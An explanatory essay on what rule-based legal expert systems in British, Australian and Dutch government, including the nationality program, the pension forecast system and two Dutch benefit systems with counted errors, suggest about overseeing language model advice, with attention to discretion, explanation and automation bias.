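# What earlier expert systems in government teach about overseeing language model advice

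## Rule-based expert systems and language models in government offices

An expert system is a computer program that applies explicit rules to the facts of a case and returns a conclusion, usually with the rules it used. The best-known early ones were developed in laboratories in the 1970s for problems such as choosing an antimicrobial drug. From the 1980s, governments in Britain, the Netherlands, Australia and the United States applied the idea to legal questions, such as whether a person qualifies for a benefit, how much compensation a veteran should get, who is a citizen, and how much tax someone owes. The user was typically an officer, meaning the public official who works with the system and who legally makes the decision or answers for it.

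Officers and members of the public now get advice on the same sorts of question from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models work very differently from expert systems, so it isn't obvious which of the problems offices had with expert systems will come back. Judging that requires a fairly concrete understanding of how both kinds of program work.

### What an expert system does with a claim

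*An Overview of Expert Systems* (Gevarter, 1982), written for NASA, divides an expert system into a knowledge base, an inference procedure that applies it, and a working memory that holds the facts of the current case. People usually call a knowledge base made of if-then rules a rule base. Inference here means deriving new conclusions, one step at a time, from stored rules and known facts.

In most fields, the builders of an expert system first had to get the rules from a human expert, which could take weeks or months of interviews. Law looked easier because legislatures write the rules down. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes turning much of Britain's nationality statute into rules, and reports that the problem of extracting knowledge was almost entirely absent.

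An invented benefit shows the mechanics. Suppose a statute creates a heating allowance, with four provisions:

1. A person qualifies if they are 70 or over on 1 November, live in a private home, and have a household income below £300 a week.
2. Household income is the person's own income plus the income of any partner who lives with them.
3. The allowance is £400 for the winter if household income is below £200 a week, and £250 if it is £200 or more.
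4. Where household income is £300 or more, the officer may still pay £250 if refusal would cause hardship.

A programmer might store the first two provisions like this:

```
claimant qualifies
    if claimant is 70 or over on 1 November
    and claimant lives in a private home
    and household income is W
    and W is below 300

household income is W
    if claimant has a partner living with them
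    and claimant's income is A
    and partner's income is B
    and W = A + B

household income is A
    if claimant has no partner living with them
    and claimant's income is A
```

Joan Pratt, who is 74, puts in a claim. The officer asks the system whether she qualifies. The program looks for a rule with that conclusion and checks its conditions in order, treating each as a smaller problem to solve. Her date of birth is already on file, so the age condition needs only a calculation. The file doesn't show whether she lives in a private home, so the program displays the question on screen and the officer answers yes. Household income has rules of its own, so the program moves to those rules and checks whether Joan has a partner living with her. She lives with her partner, Dennis. Her income is £180 a week and his is £90. The total is £270, which is below £300, so Joan qualifies, and a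 further rule for provision 3 sets the allowance at £250.

In this method, called backward chaining, the program starts from the conclusion and works back to the facts it needs. Forward chaining starts from the facts and derives whatever follows from them, and Gevarter warns that without some guidance it derives everything possible, whether or not it is wanted. Working backwards also keeps the interview short. If Joan had been 66, the program would have stopped at the first condition without asking about Dennis or money. Dayal and Johnson, both from the Australian supplier SoftLaw, stressed this advantage over paper forms, which present every question to everyone, in *A web-based Revolution in Australian Public Administration* (2000).

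If the question about a partner seems odd, the officer can type "why" to see the rule that produced it. The program needs the answer to work out household income, which it needs to decide whether Joan qualifies. At the end, the officer can type "how" to see the rules and facts behind the result. *Knowledge Representation Issues*, a textbook account on artint.info, adds a "whynot" question for conclusions that the program failed to reach, which is the one a refused claimant would care about. The system can use the same record of rules and facts to print reasons for the letter: Joan qualifies because she was over 70 on 1 November, lives in a private home and has a household income of £270 against a limit of £300; she gets £250 because that income is not below £200.

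Printed reasons matter because the law often requires them. Groothuis (2006), in *Applying ICTs in Juridical Decision-making bij Government Agencies in The Netherlands*, explains that Dutch law requires an agency to state the grounds of a decision in the decision itself, and that for an automated decision this means explaining the program's reasoning. An expert system's trace accurately records what the program did, but it can't show whether the program did what the statute requires.

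Keeping the rules apart from the program that applies them was supposed to make changes easy too. If parliament raises the income limit to £320, a programmer edits one number. Sergot and colleagues list ease of modification among the advantages of the method, but once they had hundreds of rules, even a minor change was not always easy to fit in. Whether it forced a major restructuring was "largely a matter of luck", because it depended on whether they had happened to choose a convenient concept at the start. For example, if an amendment to the heating allowance counted a partner's income only from the day the partner moved in, every rule that mentions a partner would need a date.

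### Why governments wanted them

Dayal and Johnson describe agencies struggling with legislation that repeated amendments had made intricate and that kept changing. Front-line staff applied it under pressure and largely from memory. They mostly trusted their own decisions but were less sure about their colleagues'. Agencies measured throughput and seldom audited whether decisions were right. Based on file audits by SoftLaw's clients, Dayal and Johnson suggest that an agency was doing well if only 25% of its primary decisions were wrong.

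That figure deserves some suspicion because it came without a breakdown from people who were selling the remedy. But the general diagnosis had support from John McMillan, an official with no commercial interest in it. As Commonwealth Ombudsman, he investigated complaints against Australian federal agencies. McMillan (2007), in *Automated assistance to administrative decision-making*, ranked the complexity of the system above the competence or integrity of administrators as the most important cause of people's complaints. Some agencies had more than 20,000 staff across the country who were all meant to apply the same law in the same way. The welfare agency Centrelink carried out about 4.4 million reviews of eligibility and entitlement in the 2003 financial year, according to CIO Australia's *Government review finds humans better experts than software*. Expert systems offered the prospect of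 accurate and consistent decisions at lower cost.

Part of the saving was to come from office staff needing to know less. Dayal and Johnson say openly that the aim was to let people make determinations without knowing the rules. They compare expert systems to calculators, which schools once resisted because pupils would stop learning to work out square roots, but which everyone now accepts. The comparison is limited because arithmetic doesn't change with every budget, and people who use calculators don't have to defend the method on appeal.

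Legal expert systems had doubters from early on. Leith (2010), a critic of the whole enterprise, looks back on the 1980s in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*. According to Leith, funders believed they could turn rules of law into a formal system that gave advice, and many lawyers went along because law schools of the time taught an overly simple picture of law as rules. Leith thinks most supposedly working systems prove on inspection to be unused, oversold and little different from a checklist. A checklist would handle much of Joan's claim, but the objection has more force where the words of the statute need interpreting.

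### Who makes the decision

Groothuis separates systems that support a civil servant from systems that produce decisions without human involvement. For the heating allowance, a supporting system would propose £250 for the officer to approve. A fully automated system would take Joan's age and income from government databases, calculate the amount and post the letter without an official reading any of it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, also lists several lighter kinds of help, such as showing the officer relevant case law at the right moment or preparing a preliminary assessment.

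Members of the public can also use such a system themselves. Joan or her daughter could answer the questions at home and learn what Joan would probably get. Dayal and Johnson hoped this would give people more control over their dealings with government. They also report an earlier Ombudsman's worry that schemes which leave people to assess their own entitlements shift too much of the risk onto them. An online tool could reduce that risk by explaining each question, but it could also increase it if Joan never claims because the tool wrongly told her she had no chance.

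Which of these arrangements an agency has chosen matters a good deal in law. McMillan argues that even where legislation authorises a fully automated decision, the system should identify an officer who bears ultimate responsibility for it. In practice, advising and deciding can be hard to tell apart. An officer who approves every £250 the system recommends without checking it has the legal power to decide but isn't really using it. McMillan also observes that officers tend to believe the answer an IT system gives them, even when a data-entry error has made it false. Accepting a system's output without the checking that the task requires is called over-reliance, or automation bias.

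### Closed rules and discretion

Provision 3 is a closed rule because it leaves no room for judgement once the officer knows the household income. Many benefit formulas are also closed, even when they are very complicated.

Provision 2 requires some judgement, although it looks fully specified, because someone must decide whether Dennis is Joan's partner or a friend who rents the spare room. If he is a lodger, Joan's household income is £180 and she gets £400. Dayal and Johnson give the example of whether a houseboat is a house, and write, "Logical intricacy can be reliably automated. Judgements cannot." Their systems present such questions to the user, with explanatory notes and summaries of precedents. Sergot and colleagues handled vague terms in the simplest way, by assuming that the term applies and attaching that assumption to the answer as a condition, as in "Joan gets £250, if Dennis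 is her partner."

Provision 4 gives the officer discretion, a power to choose between outcomes after weighing the circumstances. The word "may" usually signals it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also counts broad standards, such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person", as discretion, so the line between judgement and discretion isn't sharp. A rule base can represent a discretionary power in a limited way. Sergot and colleagues wrote one rule for the standard case and another with the extra condition that the minister decides it should apply. For the heating allowance, the program would ask whether the officer has decided to pay on grounds of hardship, leaving the officer to weigh the circumstances.

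In 2004 Australia's Administrative Review Council, which advised the government on administrative law, concluded that systems which make decisions themselves are generally suitable only where no discretion is involved. It was concerned about fettering, in which a fixed formula replaces a choice that the law requires someone to make afresh each time. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that the courts have not yet given definitive guidance on whether a person must exercise every discretion, and tells agencies to avoid automating any discretion until they have independent legal advice. According to CIO Australia, the National Welfare Rights Network, an Australian advocacy group, went further and argued that rule-based systems were not appropriate in administrative decision-making because no logic tree could cover every possibility in discretionary decisions.

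That claim seems right about provision 4 but wrong about provision 3, since a program can apply the formula. The difficult cases are in between, where a system gives partial support by handling some steps of a legal task and leaving the rest to the officer. If Dennis earned £140, household income would be £320 and the screen would show "does not qualify". Provision 4 would still be in the statute, but the officer would have to remember to check it.

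### Three ways to fail

Maintenance means updating a system when the law, policy or connected systems change, and checking that the update is correct. It fails if the limit rises to £320 and the rule base still has £300. Legal fidelity is how closely a system's rules or answers match the law in force, including its procedures and the duty to give reasons. It suffers if a programmer leaves out provision 4 or the letter omits the grounds for the decision. Deskilling happens when a person or an office gradually loses the ability to do the task without the system, until nobody at the counter can work out Joan's allowance from the statute.

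### The same question put to a language model

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how likely each possible continuation of a passage is. Joan's daughter might type: "Mum is 74 and her boyfriend has moved in, does she still get the heating money?" The model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. It can take the question in the daughter's own words, which the expert system can't do. But the expert system can't reach a conclusion without the boyfriend's income, whereas a language model can, though a good one will often ask for a missing fact like that.

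The heating allowance is invented, so no model has learned its rules in training. For real benefits, the training text probably contains current, outdated and garbled versions of the rules. Agencies therefore often add retrieval. The UK Government's *AI Insights* describes retrieval augmented generation as a set of techniques for including selected data in a prompt, the text that the model receives. Here a search program would find the official guidance on the heating allowance and add it to the prompt along with the question. With only four short provisions to read, a current model would very likely get Joan's case right. Real benefit law is much longer, so the answer depends partly on whether the search found the right pages and whether they were up to date.

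A language model asked the same question again will probably change its wording, and sometimes the substance too. One answer might mention the hardship power and another leave it out. This is partly because the model picks tokens at random, weighted by their probabilities. An operator can turn this off by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services still don't give the same output every time at this setting. Gond, Kamath and colleagues, in *LLM-42*, trace the remaining variation to rounding. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition slightly affects the total, and that order depends on how many other requests the machine is processing. Engineers can remove the effect, but doing so makes the system slower.

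A language model as usually deployed is not deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs, whereas the heating allowance program would return £250 for Joan's facts every time. Determinism does not guarantee good advice, however. An expert system with the wrong income limit is deterministic and gets every affected case wrong. A language model with all randomness removed would give the same answer to the same question, but a slight change in wording could still change the answer.

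Expert systems and language models also differ in the reasons they can give, and this difference is harder to remove. Fejes and Futó (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration*, argue that expert systems can supply the detailed justification that the law requires of an administrative decision, while systems based on machine learning act as black boxes. A language model will readily write out reasons for Joan's £250, and they may be good ones, but it generates them in the same way as the rest of the answer, and they may not describe how it arrived at the figure. With retrieval, the answer can link to the official guidance so that an officer can check the figure, but the link doesn't establish that the model applied the text it received. If the expert system gets Joan's claim wrong, someone can find the rule responsible and correct it. If the language model gets it wrong,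 the office can replace the guidance document or reword the model's instructions, but the model has no stored rule for the heating allowance that someone could find, and the office can only learn whether the fix worked by asking many more questions.

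## Britain in the 1980s: nationality and benefit law written as programs

The British Nationality Act 1981 is 73 pages long and introduced several new classes of citizenship. In July and August 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of those pages into logical rules without expert legal help. Her group, Sergot and colleagues, had chosen the Act partly because it was controversial and they hoped that spelling out its definitions would clarify what people were arguing about. The Act was also convenient because it was mostly self-contained and so new that it had no case law.

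The group wrote the rules in a form close to Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of if-then rules. The whole translation came to about 500 rules, which was too many for their microcomputers. By December 1983 they had a smaller program running, with about 150 rules on how people acquire citizenship. They tried it on a limited number of real and imaginary people, and never intended to turn it into a fully working system.

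### Citizenship by birth, from statute to query

Section 1(1) covers people born in the United Kingdom on or after 1 January 1983, when the Act took effect. Such a person is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent was a British citizen or was settled in the country. Reworded a little, and without some later refinements, the rules for this are:

```
X acquires citizenship on date D under section 1(1)
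    if X's birthplace is the United Kingdom
    and X's date of birth is D
    and D is 1 January 1983 or later
    and X has a qualifying parent on D

X has a qualifying parent on D
    if P is a parent of X
    and P is a British citizen on D

X has a qualifying parent on D
    if P is a parent of X
    and P is settled in the United Kingdom on D
```

The group's first attempt concluded only that X is a British citizen. But section 1(3) gives a right of registration to certain children who are not citizens under subsections (1) or (2), so the program had to record which provision made someone a citizen, and from what date. The group also had to go back and add a date to every rule that mentioned parents, because a man can become a parent under the Act years after the birth. The Act treats him as the father only of his legitimate children, but a child can become legitimate if the parents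 marry later.

The published example concerns Peter, born on 3 May 1983. The user asks whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984, and the program works backwards from that conclusion, as it did with Joan's heating allowance. It prompts the user for Peter's date of birth, whether he is still alive, whether he was born in the UK and who his father is. His father, William, was born in 1952, before the Act took effect, so section 1(1) can't have made William a citizen. The program therefore tries the rule for people who became citizens on the day the Act took effect. That rule requires William to have held the older citizenship of the United Kingdom and Colonies and to have had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971, and the user confirms both. After checking that Peter has never renounced or lost his citizenship, the program concludes that he is a citizen under section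 1(1).

The question about the right of abode is much harder than the one about Peter's birthday because answering it means applying a different statute. Sergot and colleagues suggested that a human expert or another program could supply the answer. If the user guesses wrong, the program will still produce a complete and logical explanation of why Peter is a citizen.

### Missing facts, vague words and ministers

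Section 1(2), which covers newborn babies found abandoned in the UK, gave the group some of their worst problems. Unless someone shows otherwise, the law presumes that such a baby was born in the UK after the Act took effect, to a parent who was a citizen or settled there.

Prolog treats a statement as false if it can't prove it, a rule called negation as failure. This works well for most exceptions. If nothing brings William within an exclusion, it's reasonable to assume that he isn't excluded. With an abandoned baby, though, the program can't prove that either unknown parent was a citizen or settled, so it concludes that neither was. It treats this as having shown otherwise, and the presumption fails. The baby is denied citizenship because nobody knows who the parents are, which is the situation the presumption was meant to cover.

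To get the right answer, the program needs positive evidence that neither parent qualifies. But proving that someone is not a citizen means ruling out every route to citizenship in the Act, and there were too many to write out. The group settled for asking the user, and only once both parents had been identified. The group also noticed that if the parents turned up later and didn't qualify, the earlier conclusion would have to be withdrawn, which the Act made no provision for. Finding such gaps is a plausible use for the program even if no officer ever decides a case with it. The idea that such programs could help with drafting also came up at a demonstration in January 1984, attended by Home Office officials who had helped draft the Act.

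Other provisions depend on what would have happened if, for instance, someone had not died. The group handled these by writing a second set of rules for people who had died but had met all the other conditions before their death. This was tedious and made the rule base much longer.

The Act's chain of definitions ends in vague terms such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English", which it does not define further. The group could have added rules of thumb based on past cases to help the user apply these terms but chose not to, so the program's answers remain conditional on the user's judgment. Section 3(4) also gives the Secretary of State, the minister responsible, discretion to extend a twelve-month limit to six years in special circumstances if he "thinks fit". The program takes only his decision as input, so it doesn't help an official who has to advise him on whether the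 circumstances are special.

### Supplementary Benefit and the research demonstrator

Supplementary Benefit was a much harder test of writing law as a program. It was the safety net for people whose resources didn't cover their needs, and its rules filled some 600 pages that parliament and ministers had heavily amended. Clerks at the Department of Health and Social Security (DHSS) had no formal legal training and applied the rules using an official handbook, the S-Manual, which was about as long as the legislation.

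In July 1985 a minister told parliament that the department did not yet use expert systems widely but was helping to develop a demonstrator for benefit assessment, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, *HC Deb 01 July 1985 vol 82 cc65-6W*, 1985). The money came from the Alvey programme, a government research effort in information technology that cost £200 million in public funds by Leith's figure. The computer companies ICL and Logica worked on the demonstrator with the universities of Lancaster and Surrey and the Imperial College group.

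The project's aims, described in *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law* by Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues, included one system to support the clerks who assessed claims and another to advise claimants on what they would probably get. The builders of the clerks' system started from the S-Manual, and those of the claimants' system from handbooks for advice workers. Using different sources made practical sense. For example, the S-Manual reduced the rule on people who care for someone "severely disabled" mainly to whether the disabled person was entitled to Attendance Allowance, another benefit. A clerk could look that up, but an outside adviser might not be able to. However, officials amended the manual separately from the law, so nobody could be sure that the two agreed. A clerks' system based on the manual would repeat any mistake in it on every claim affected.

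Imperial College also wrote a separate program directly from the legislation. Two people new to the work produced 450 rules in about two months, covering an estimated 90% of the relevant law. They called these statistics "largely meaningless", partly because they might have missed problems without noticing.

One problem Bench-Capon and colleagues noticed was a circular definition of full-time work. A claimant was in full-time work if working at least 35 hours a week, subject to exceptions. One exception was for certain self-employed people who were working "within the meaning of" that same rule. A program that follows this literally will loop, because it has to check the exception to determine whether someone is in full-time work, but the exception itself depends on whether they are in full-time work. Software can detect the loop, but someone still has to decide what the regulation means.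 The team eventually gave the same phrase two different meanings in different places.

Another regulation dealt with capital paid in instalments. An instalment counted as income if treating it as capital would bring the claimant's capital to no more than £3,000, and otherwise it counted as capital. Suppose a claimant has £2,000 and is due two instalments, of £500 and £600. Counting both as income is consistent with the regulation, because either one alone would bring the capital to no more than £2,600. But counting both as capital is also consistent, because together they bring it to £3,100. The S-Manual gave no guidance, apparently because the situation didn't arise in practice. A programmer would have to choose one of the answers, and a clerk using the finished system would probably never know that the programmer had made a choice.

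The paper also sketches a different way to support a clerk, in which the clerk would make the assessment and the program would compare it with the rules and point out disagreements for the clerk to resolve. This seems a good way to preserve skill and limit over-reliance, since the clerk has to reach a view first. The group was still developing the software for it.

The demonstrator project ran until 1989, and neither of its benefit systems seems to have gone into regular use in local offices. The law also changed during the project, when income support replaced Supplementary Benefit in April 1988, about a year after the Imperial College group published its work. The department was meanwhile computerising benefit assessment through a separate programme of office microcomputers. A trial in 1984 suggested that these would save between 1,650 and 2,000 posts, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 22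 July 1985 vol 83 c402W* (1985). By November 1987 staff were adapting the machines to income support, as Hansard's *HC Deb 24 November 1987 vol 123 cc174-5W* (1987) records.

### The pension forecast system

The department did put one expert system into full operation. Clerks used the Retirement Pension Forecast and Advice system (RPFA) to tell people by letter whether they could expect a state pension and how much. Bench-Capon (1989), in *Deep Models, Normative Reasoning and Legal Expert Systems*, reports that it handled more than 300,000 cases a year, saved about 1.7 million a year (presumably pounds), and paid back its development cost in less than a year.

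A forecast depended on a person's work and contribution record, marriages, children and time abroad, and some married women could substitute their husband's contributions for their own. Forecasts that clerks made by hand were slow, expensive and too often wrong. The individual rules weren't hard to apply, but there were many of them, they interacted, and clerks tended to overlook the ones that rarely came up. A program suits this work because it checks even the rare rules every time.

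RPFA's designers also sensibly excluded people who had worked abroad. The system didn't attempt a forecast for them, and a person dealt with the case instead. One simple check identified these cases, so clerks did not need to judge whether a case was too difficult for the program.

RPFA required no judgement, and Bench-Capon says programmers could have written it in a conventional language. They used a commercial expert system package because it was quicker and they expected the result to be easier to maintain. He gives no before-and-after error rates like those Dutch researchers later collected for housing and social assistance decisions, so it's unclear how much more accurate the letters became. It's also unclear how long the system stayed in use or how well it coped with later changes in pension law.

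### Should the rules mirror the statute?

RPFA's designers based its rules on pension law but didn't follow the statute's structure. Bench-Capon thought a legal rule base should follow that structure wherever possible, with each rule paraphrasing an identifiable provision. When Parliament amends a section, a programmer can then find the corresponding rule and replace it.

Routen and Bench-Capon (1991), in *Hierarchical formalizations*, illustrate the argument with an old pension for people who were over pensionable age on 5 July 1948. Another section defined pensionable age as 65 for men and 60 for women. If a system builder had asked an expert in August 1978 who could get this pension, the expert might well have said men over 95 and women over 90, which was right at the time. A year later that answer would have been wrong, even though the law had not changed, because a man who had just turned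 95 would have been 64 in July 1948.

Storing the latest qualifying dates of birth would fix that problem but create another. If Parliament changed the definition of pensionable age, as it did in 1995 to equalise men's and women's pension ages, a programmer who updated the definition would get no warning that the dates in the pension rule also needed changing. In a rule base that mirrors the statute, the pension rule refers to pensionable age and the definition appears once, so one edit is enough. It's also easier to check, because a lawyer can compare each section with its rule without reconstructing the arithmetic behind the dates.

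Routen and Bench-Capon criticise programs that give up these advantages for convenience. Their example is a Prolog program for Canadian tax law, written in a style that would have allowed the programmer to put the birth dates straight into the pension rule. Bench-Capon makes a similar complaint about rules taken from experts. Each rule may be defensible by reference to a statute or case, but the rule base doesn't link it directly to that source. He thinks the missing link matters for giving reasons as well as for maintenance. An experienced immigration official might guess people's nationality quite accurately from their accent and clothes, but no one could use a program based on those guesses to apply nationality law, because accent and clothes have no legal force.

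Mirroring a statute's structure in a program isn't always easy, because statutes often state a general rule in one place and scatter the exceptions elsewhere. A programmer can fold the exceptions into one complete rule, which is logically tidy but no longer resembles any section of the statute. Routen and Bench-Capon point to a compromise, in which the general rule has a condition such as "no exception in schedule 1 applies". Some researchers disliked this because they wanted to model the law and not the layout of a document. But the layout is very useful to an office that has to keep a system up to date, because amendments change numbered provisions.

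The argument for mirroring is convincing, but it rested on worked examples. The nationality program never went into service, and the benefit that the Imperial College program covered ceased to exist, so no one learned from either program how well a mirrored rule base would work through ten years of amendments.

### Leith's objection and the reply

Leith's *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (1986) attacked the whole approach of writing law as logic programs. Leith had started a doctorate in computer science, grown sceptical of legal expert systems and moved to a law school. His examiners thought he had dismissed logic programming too quickly and asked for more on it, and the extra work became the paper. In 1987 the *Guardian* newspaper published articles on the dispute, including one by Robert Kowalski, the leader of the Imperial College group.

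Leith's central objection is that mechanically applying the written rules doesn't resolve legal problems, because the rules have unstated exceptions and courts interpret them in different ways. In his 2010 retrospective, he supports this with interviews he and a colleague conducted with barristers. A licensing specialist said that courts had already defined every word of the statute, and that people would fight over tiny points because so much money was involved. Another barrister thought the outcome of almost every case depended on the judge. Leith finds it ludicrous to imagine two opponents in court, each waving a printout that proves they should win.

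He also objects that "if ... then" means something different in logic than in ordinary language. This seems a weak argument against logic programming in general, but it is related to a real difficulty.

The word "if" in a statute sometimes means "if" and sometimes "only if", and a programmer has to choose one. Routen and Bench-Capon note that people first put legislation into logical form in the 1950s to expose such ambiguities.

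The logic programmers replied that Leith was attacking a position they didn't hold. Sergot and colleagues had written in 1986 that they were applying rules mechanically to individual cases and had not tackled the much harder problem of simulating legal reasoning. Routen and Bench-Capon say that nobody they know of thinks deduction is the whole of legal reasoning. In their view, a program works out what follows from the rules, and what the user does with that information is a separate matter.

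This reply is fair to the papers on nationality and benefits, but the movement had sometimes claimed much more. Leith quotes Kowalski as saying in 1980 that there is "only one intelligent way to process information", namely deductive inference, so it isn't surprising that a critic took the claim at face value.

Bench-Capon makes the best case for the programmers by looking at who applies the law. Cases reach the courts because somebody disputes them, so lawyers see an unrepresentative sample. Most decisions on benefits and tax are routine, and clerks make them without a lawyer. He also concedes that rules don't decide every case. A late benefit claim was acceptable if the claimant had "good cause". Being stuck at home through illness counted, unless the claimant lived with someone who could reasonably be expected to send in the claim. If past cases establish that a twelve-year-old can be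 expected to post a letter and a three-year-old can't, they still don't settle what to expect of a six-year-old, which might depend on how far away the postbox is.

By this point the two sides agree about much and disagree mainly about how many cases are routine and whether the person at the desk can tell which ones are. RPFA had an easy test for identifying routine cases. Bench-Capon accepts that in other areas the user needs vigilance and some expertise to spot an unusual case. That requirement is awkward for an agency that bought the system so that its staff would need less expertise.

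RPFA is a clear counterexample to Leith's suspicion that supposedly working systems turn out to be unused, although he could fairly reply that it was closer to a good calculator than to a lawyer. Leith was right that expert systems wouldn't replace lawyers' judgement, and he reports that by 2000 most researchers had retreated to the more modest term "decision support". He also cites Kowalski's admission in 2001 that logic programming had failed to displace conventional programming languages, but that has little bearing on whether rules can represent statutes. Kowalski maintains on his web page, *Robert Kowalski*, that logic programming has arguably been the dominant approach to representing statutes since the nationality program. Work on turning rules into code continues today. The British projects left questions about accuracy and upkeep largely unanswered, because only one of these expert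 systems is known to have gone into full operation, and it has no published error counts or record of how its rules changed.

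## The Netherlands: errors counted in housing and social assistance decisions

Two Dutch expert systems have the kind of error counts that the British projects lacked. Between 1999 and 2002, Groothuis checked the files behind 230 benefit decisions for legal errors. One system had helped to make 200 of the decisions, and the other the remaining 30. Her doctoral study was, as far as she knew, the first of how such systems performed in everyday government use on a complex legal task. Earlier Dutch experiments had taken place in laboratories.

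Dutch administrative law had no specific rules for automated decisions, but the Dutch Privacy Act had one. Groothuis reads it as allowing agencies to automate decisions as long as the people affected could present their views. Apart from that, agencies were free to use expert systems, but the resulting decisions had to meet the same standards as any others. Groothuis turned those standards into a checklist covering the benefit statute, the General Administrative Law Act (which governs how Dutch agencies make decisions), and some unwritten principles from case law, such as equal treatment. She then obtained the file for each decision and worked through the list.

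She recorded the type of each error. Errors of content affect the outcome, such as the amount. Errors of wording affect the text of the decision, including its reasons. Errors of procedure affect how the agency reached the decision, for example whether it verified the applicant's data. She also recorded whether the system had helped fully, partially or not at all with the task where the error occurred.

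### Housing assistance: a million decisions a year

The Dutch Ministry of Planning developed a system called IHS in the late 1980s to decide applications for housing assistance. It processed 75% of application forms without human involvement. For the other 25%, a civil servant typed in the data the program required and saw an intermediate conclusion after each entry. In every case the program composed the decision letter and machinery put it in an envelope, and nobody read it before it was sent.

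Between July 1997 and July 1998 the ministry made 1,031,000 decisions on first applications. Groothuis took a random sample of 200 and found 21 errors, none of them in the content of a decision. Her explanation is that the rules for calculating the amount were complicated but closed.

That's a very good result, though it doesn't mean IHS got every amount right. If 1.5% of that year's decisions had been wrong, or more than 15,000, a random sample of 200 would still have contained no errors about one time in twenty. Groothuis writes that the system applied its algorithms "without ever making a mistake", which fairly describes the arithmetic, but a programmer can misstate a rule. If that rule applied to only one applicant in a thousand, a sample of 200 would miss every affected case about 82% of the time. Groothuis recommends that agencies also look for faults in citizens' complaints and in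 case law, which seems a better way to find rare ones.

The amounts also depended on the accuracy of the data. In three of the 200 cases, IHS did not verify data when the law required it. In two others, a civil servant mistyped data from the application form, but this didn't change the amount.

The remaining 16 errors were letters that didn't state the grounds of the decision as the law requires. IHS assembled its letters from standard blocks of text, and a few of the blocks left out steps of the reasoning, which made the grounds incomprehensible. Sixteen letters in 200 is 8%, which suggests that around 80,000 people got a letter like this in the year (with a margin of error from roughly 50,000 to 130,000). The amounts in the 16 letters were right, but the recipients couldn't easily check this, so they had no good basis for deciding whether to object.

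An expert system can keep a perfect record of how it reached a figure and still send out a letter that doesn't explain it. Somebody has to write the text that explains the record's reasoning, and that text can be wrong or incomplete even when the rules are correct. The fault was easy to fix, since rewriting a few blocks of text would have corrected all the later letters.

### Social assistance: 30 files from one municipality

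Groothuis's other study examined MR-ABW, a system that a Dutch software company developed in the 1990s. About 20% of Dutch municipalities used it to decide claims under the General Assistance Act, the law on basic income support. The system's database held the Act, local regulations, case law and the general rules of administrative law.

MR-ABW left much more to the officer than IHS did. It displayed questions about the applicant, such as date of birth and income, and gave an intermediate conclusion after each answer. It then produced an advisory report and a draft decision. The draft opened in a word processor, where the officer could edit it or print it unchanged.

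In 1999 the social security department of one municipality made 1,145 decisions on first applications with the system's help. Groothuis picked 30 at random and found 25 errors. She discussed each one with the department's manager, who agreed that these cases contained errors. The table gives the breakdown for both systems.

| System | Support for the task | Content | Wording | Procedure | Total errors |
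|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHS (200 decisions) | Full | 0 | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| | Partial | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | **All** | **0** | **16** | **5** | **21** |
| MR-ABW (30 decisions) | Full | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | Partial | 5 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| | None | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| | **All** | **8** | **12** | **5** | **25** |

Only one MR-ABW error occurred in a task that the system fully supported. The Act allowed the municipality to disregard part of the earnings of a parent with a child under five, which would raise the benefit. The applicant in this case qualified but didn't get the higher amount. Groothuis found no fault in the program and thinks the officer probably answered one of its questions wrongly.

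Sixteen errors occurred where the system gave partial support, and eleven of these were decisions with inadequate reasons. The system had drafted the reasons but left some out, or omitted important steps from a calculation. The officers could have corrected the text but did not.

The other five involved sanctions, which are penalties a municipality can impose on someone who applies for or receives the benefit. Article 14(2) of the Act specifies circumstances the officer must weigh before imposing one. MR-ABW supplied a draft text for the sanction but gave no help with weighing the circumstances. In all five cases the officer used the draft without weighing them.

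The remaining eight errors were in tasks where MR-ABW gave no help and the officers relied only on their own knowledge. Five of these errors were failures to follow procedural rules.

Groothuis concludes that officers may rely too much on the system and stop using their own knowledge where they need it. The sanction cases show how this could happen. An officer imposing a sanction has to decide whether it is right for the person and write up the decision. The program did the writing, so the officer had a document that looked finished before deciding anything. An officer writing without the program would at least have had to think of something to write about the person.

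Partial support may not give officers more time for the steps that need judgement, even though they no longer have to do the calculations. Besseling, van Dijk and colleagues (2000), in *ICT in sociaal beleid*, a study by the Dutch research organisation TNO, reported that when computers freed up time in social policy work, organisations almost always used it to cut budgets. Groothuis doesn't say whether this had happened in her municipality.

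### How far the numbers support the explanation

Of the 30 decisions sampled, 11 (37%) had inadequate reasons because of an uncorrected draft, but the sample is so small that the true share for that municipality's 1,145 decisions could plausibly have been anywhere from about a fifth to a half. The 25 errors are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many of them repeat one another. All five sanction errors are the same omission, and a few badly written blocks of text may account for the 11 inadequate letters. The 16 errors under partial support might be better understood as two or three weaknesses in the system that officers repeatedly failed to compensate for.

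Groothuis also doesn't report how many tasks of each kind the officers did, so we can't calculate an error rate per task. If a typical decision contained twice as many partially supported tasks as unsupported ones, officers were equally error-prone at both, and the difference between 16 errors and 8 isn't evidence that partial support had any effect. Task counts are less likely to explain the contrast with full support. For those error rates to be equal, officers would have to have done sixteen times as many partially supported tasks as fully supported ones, which seems very unlikely with a program designed mainly to apply rules.

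But the fully supported tasks were probably easier to begin with, because developers automate the steps they can reduce to closed rules and leave the others to the officer. With or without a computer, people tend to make more mistakes when weighing someone's personal circumstances than when checking whether a child is under five. Groothuis had no comparison group of officers who decided similar claims unaided, so she couldn't separate the effect of the system from the difficulty of the task. Her figures therefore can't show that MR-ABW made the officers worse at anything, and it may have made their decisions better overall.

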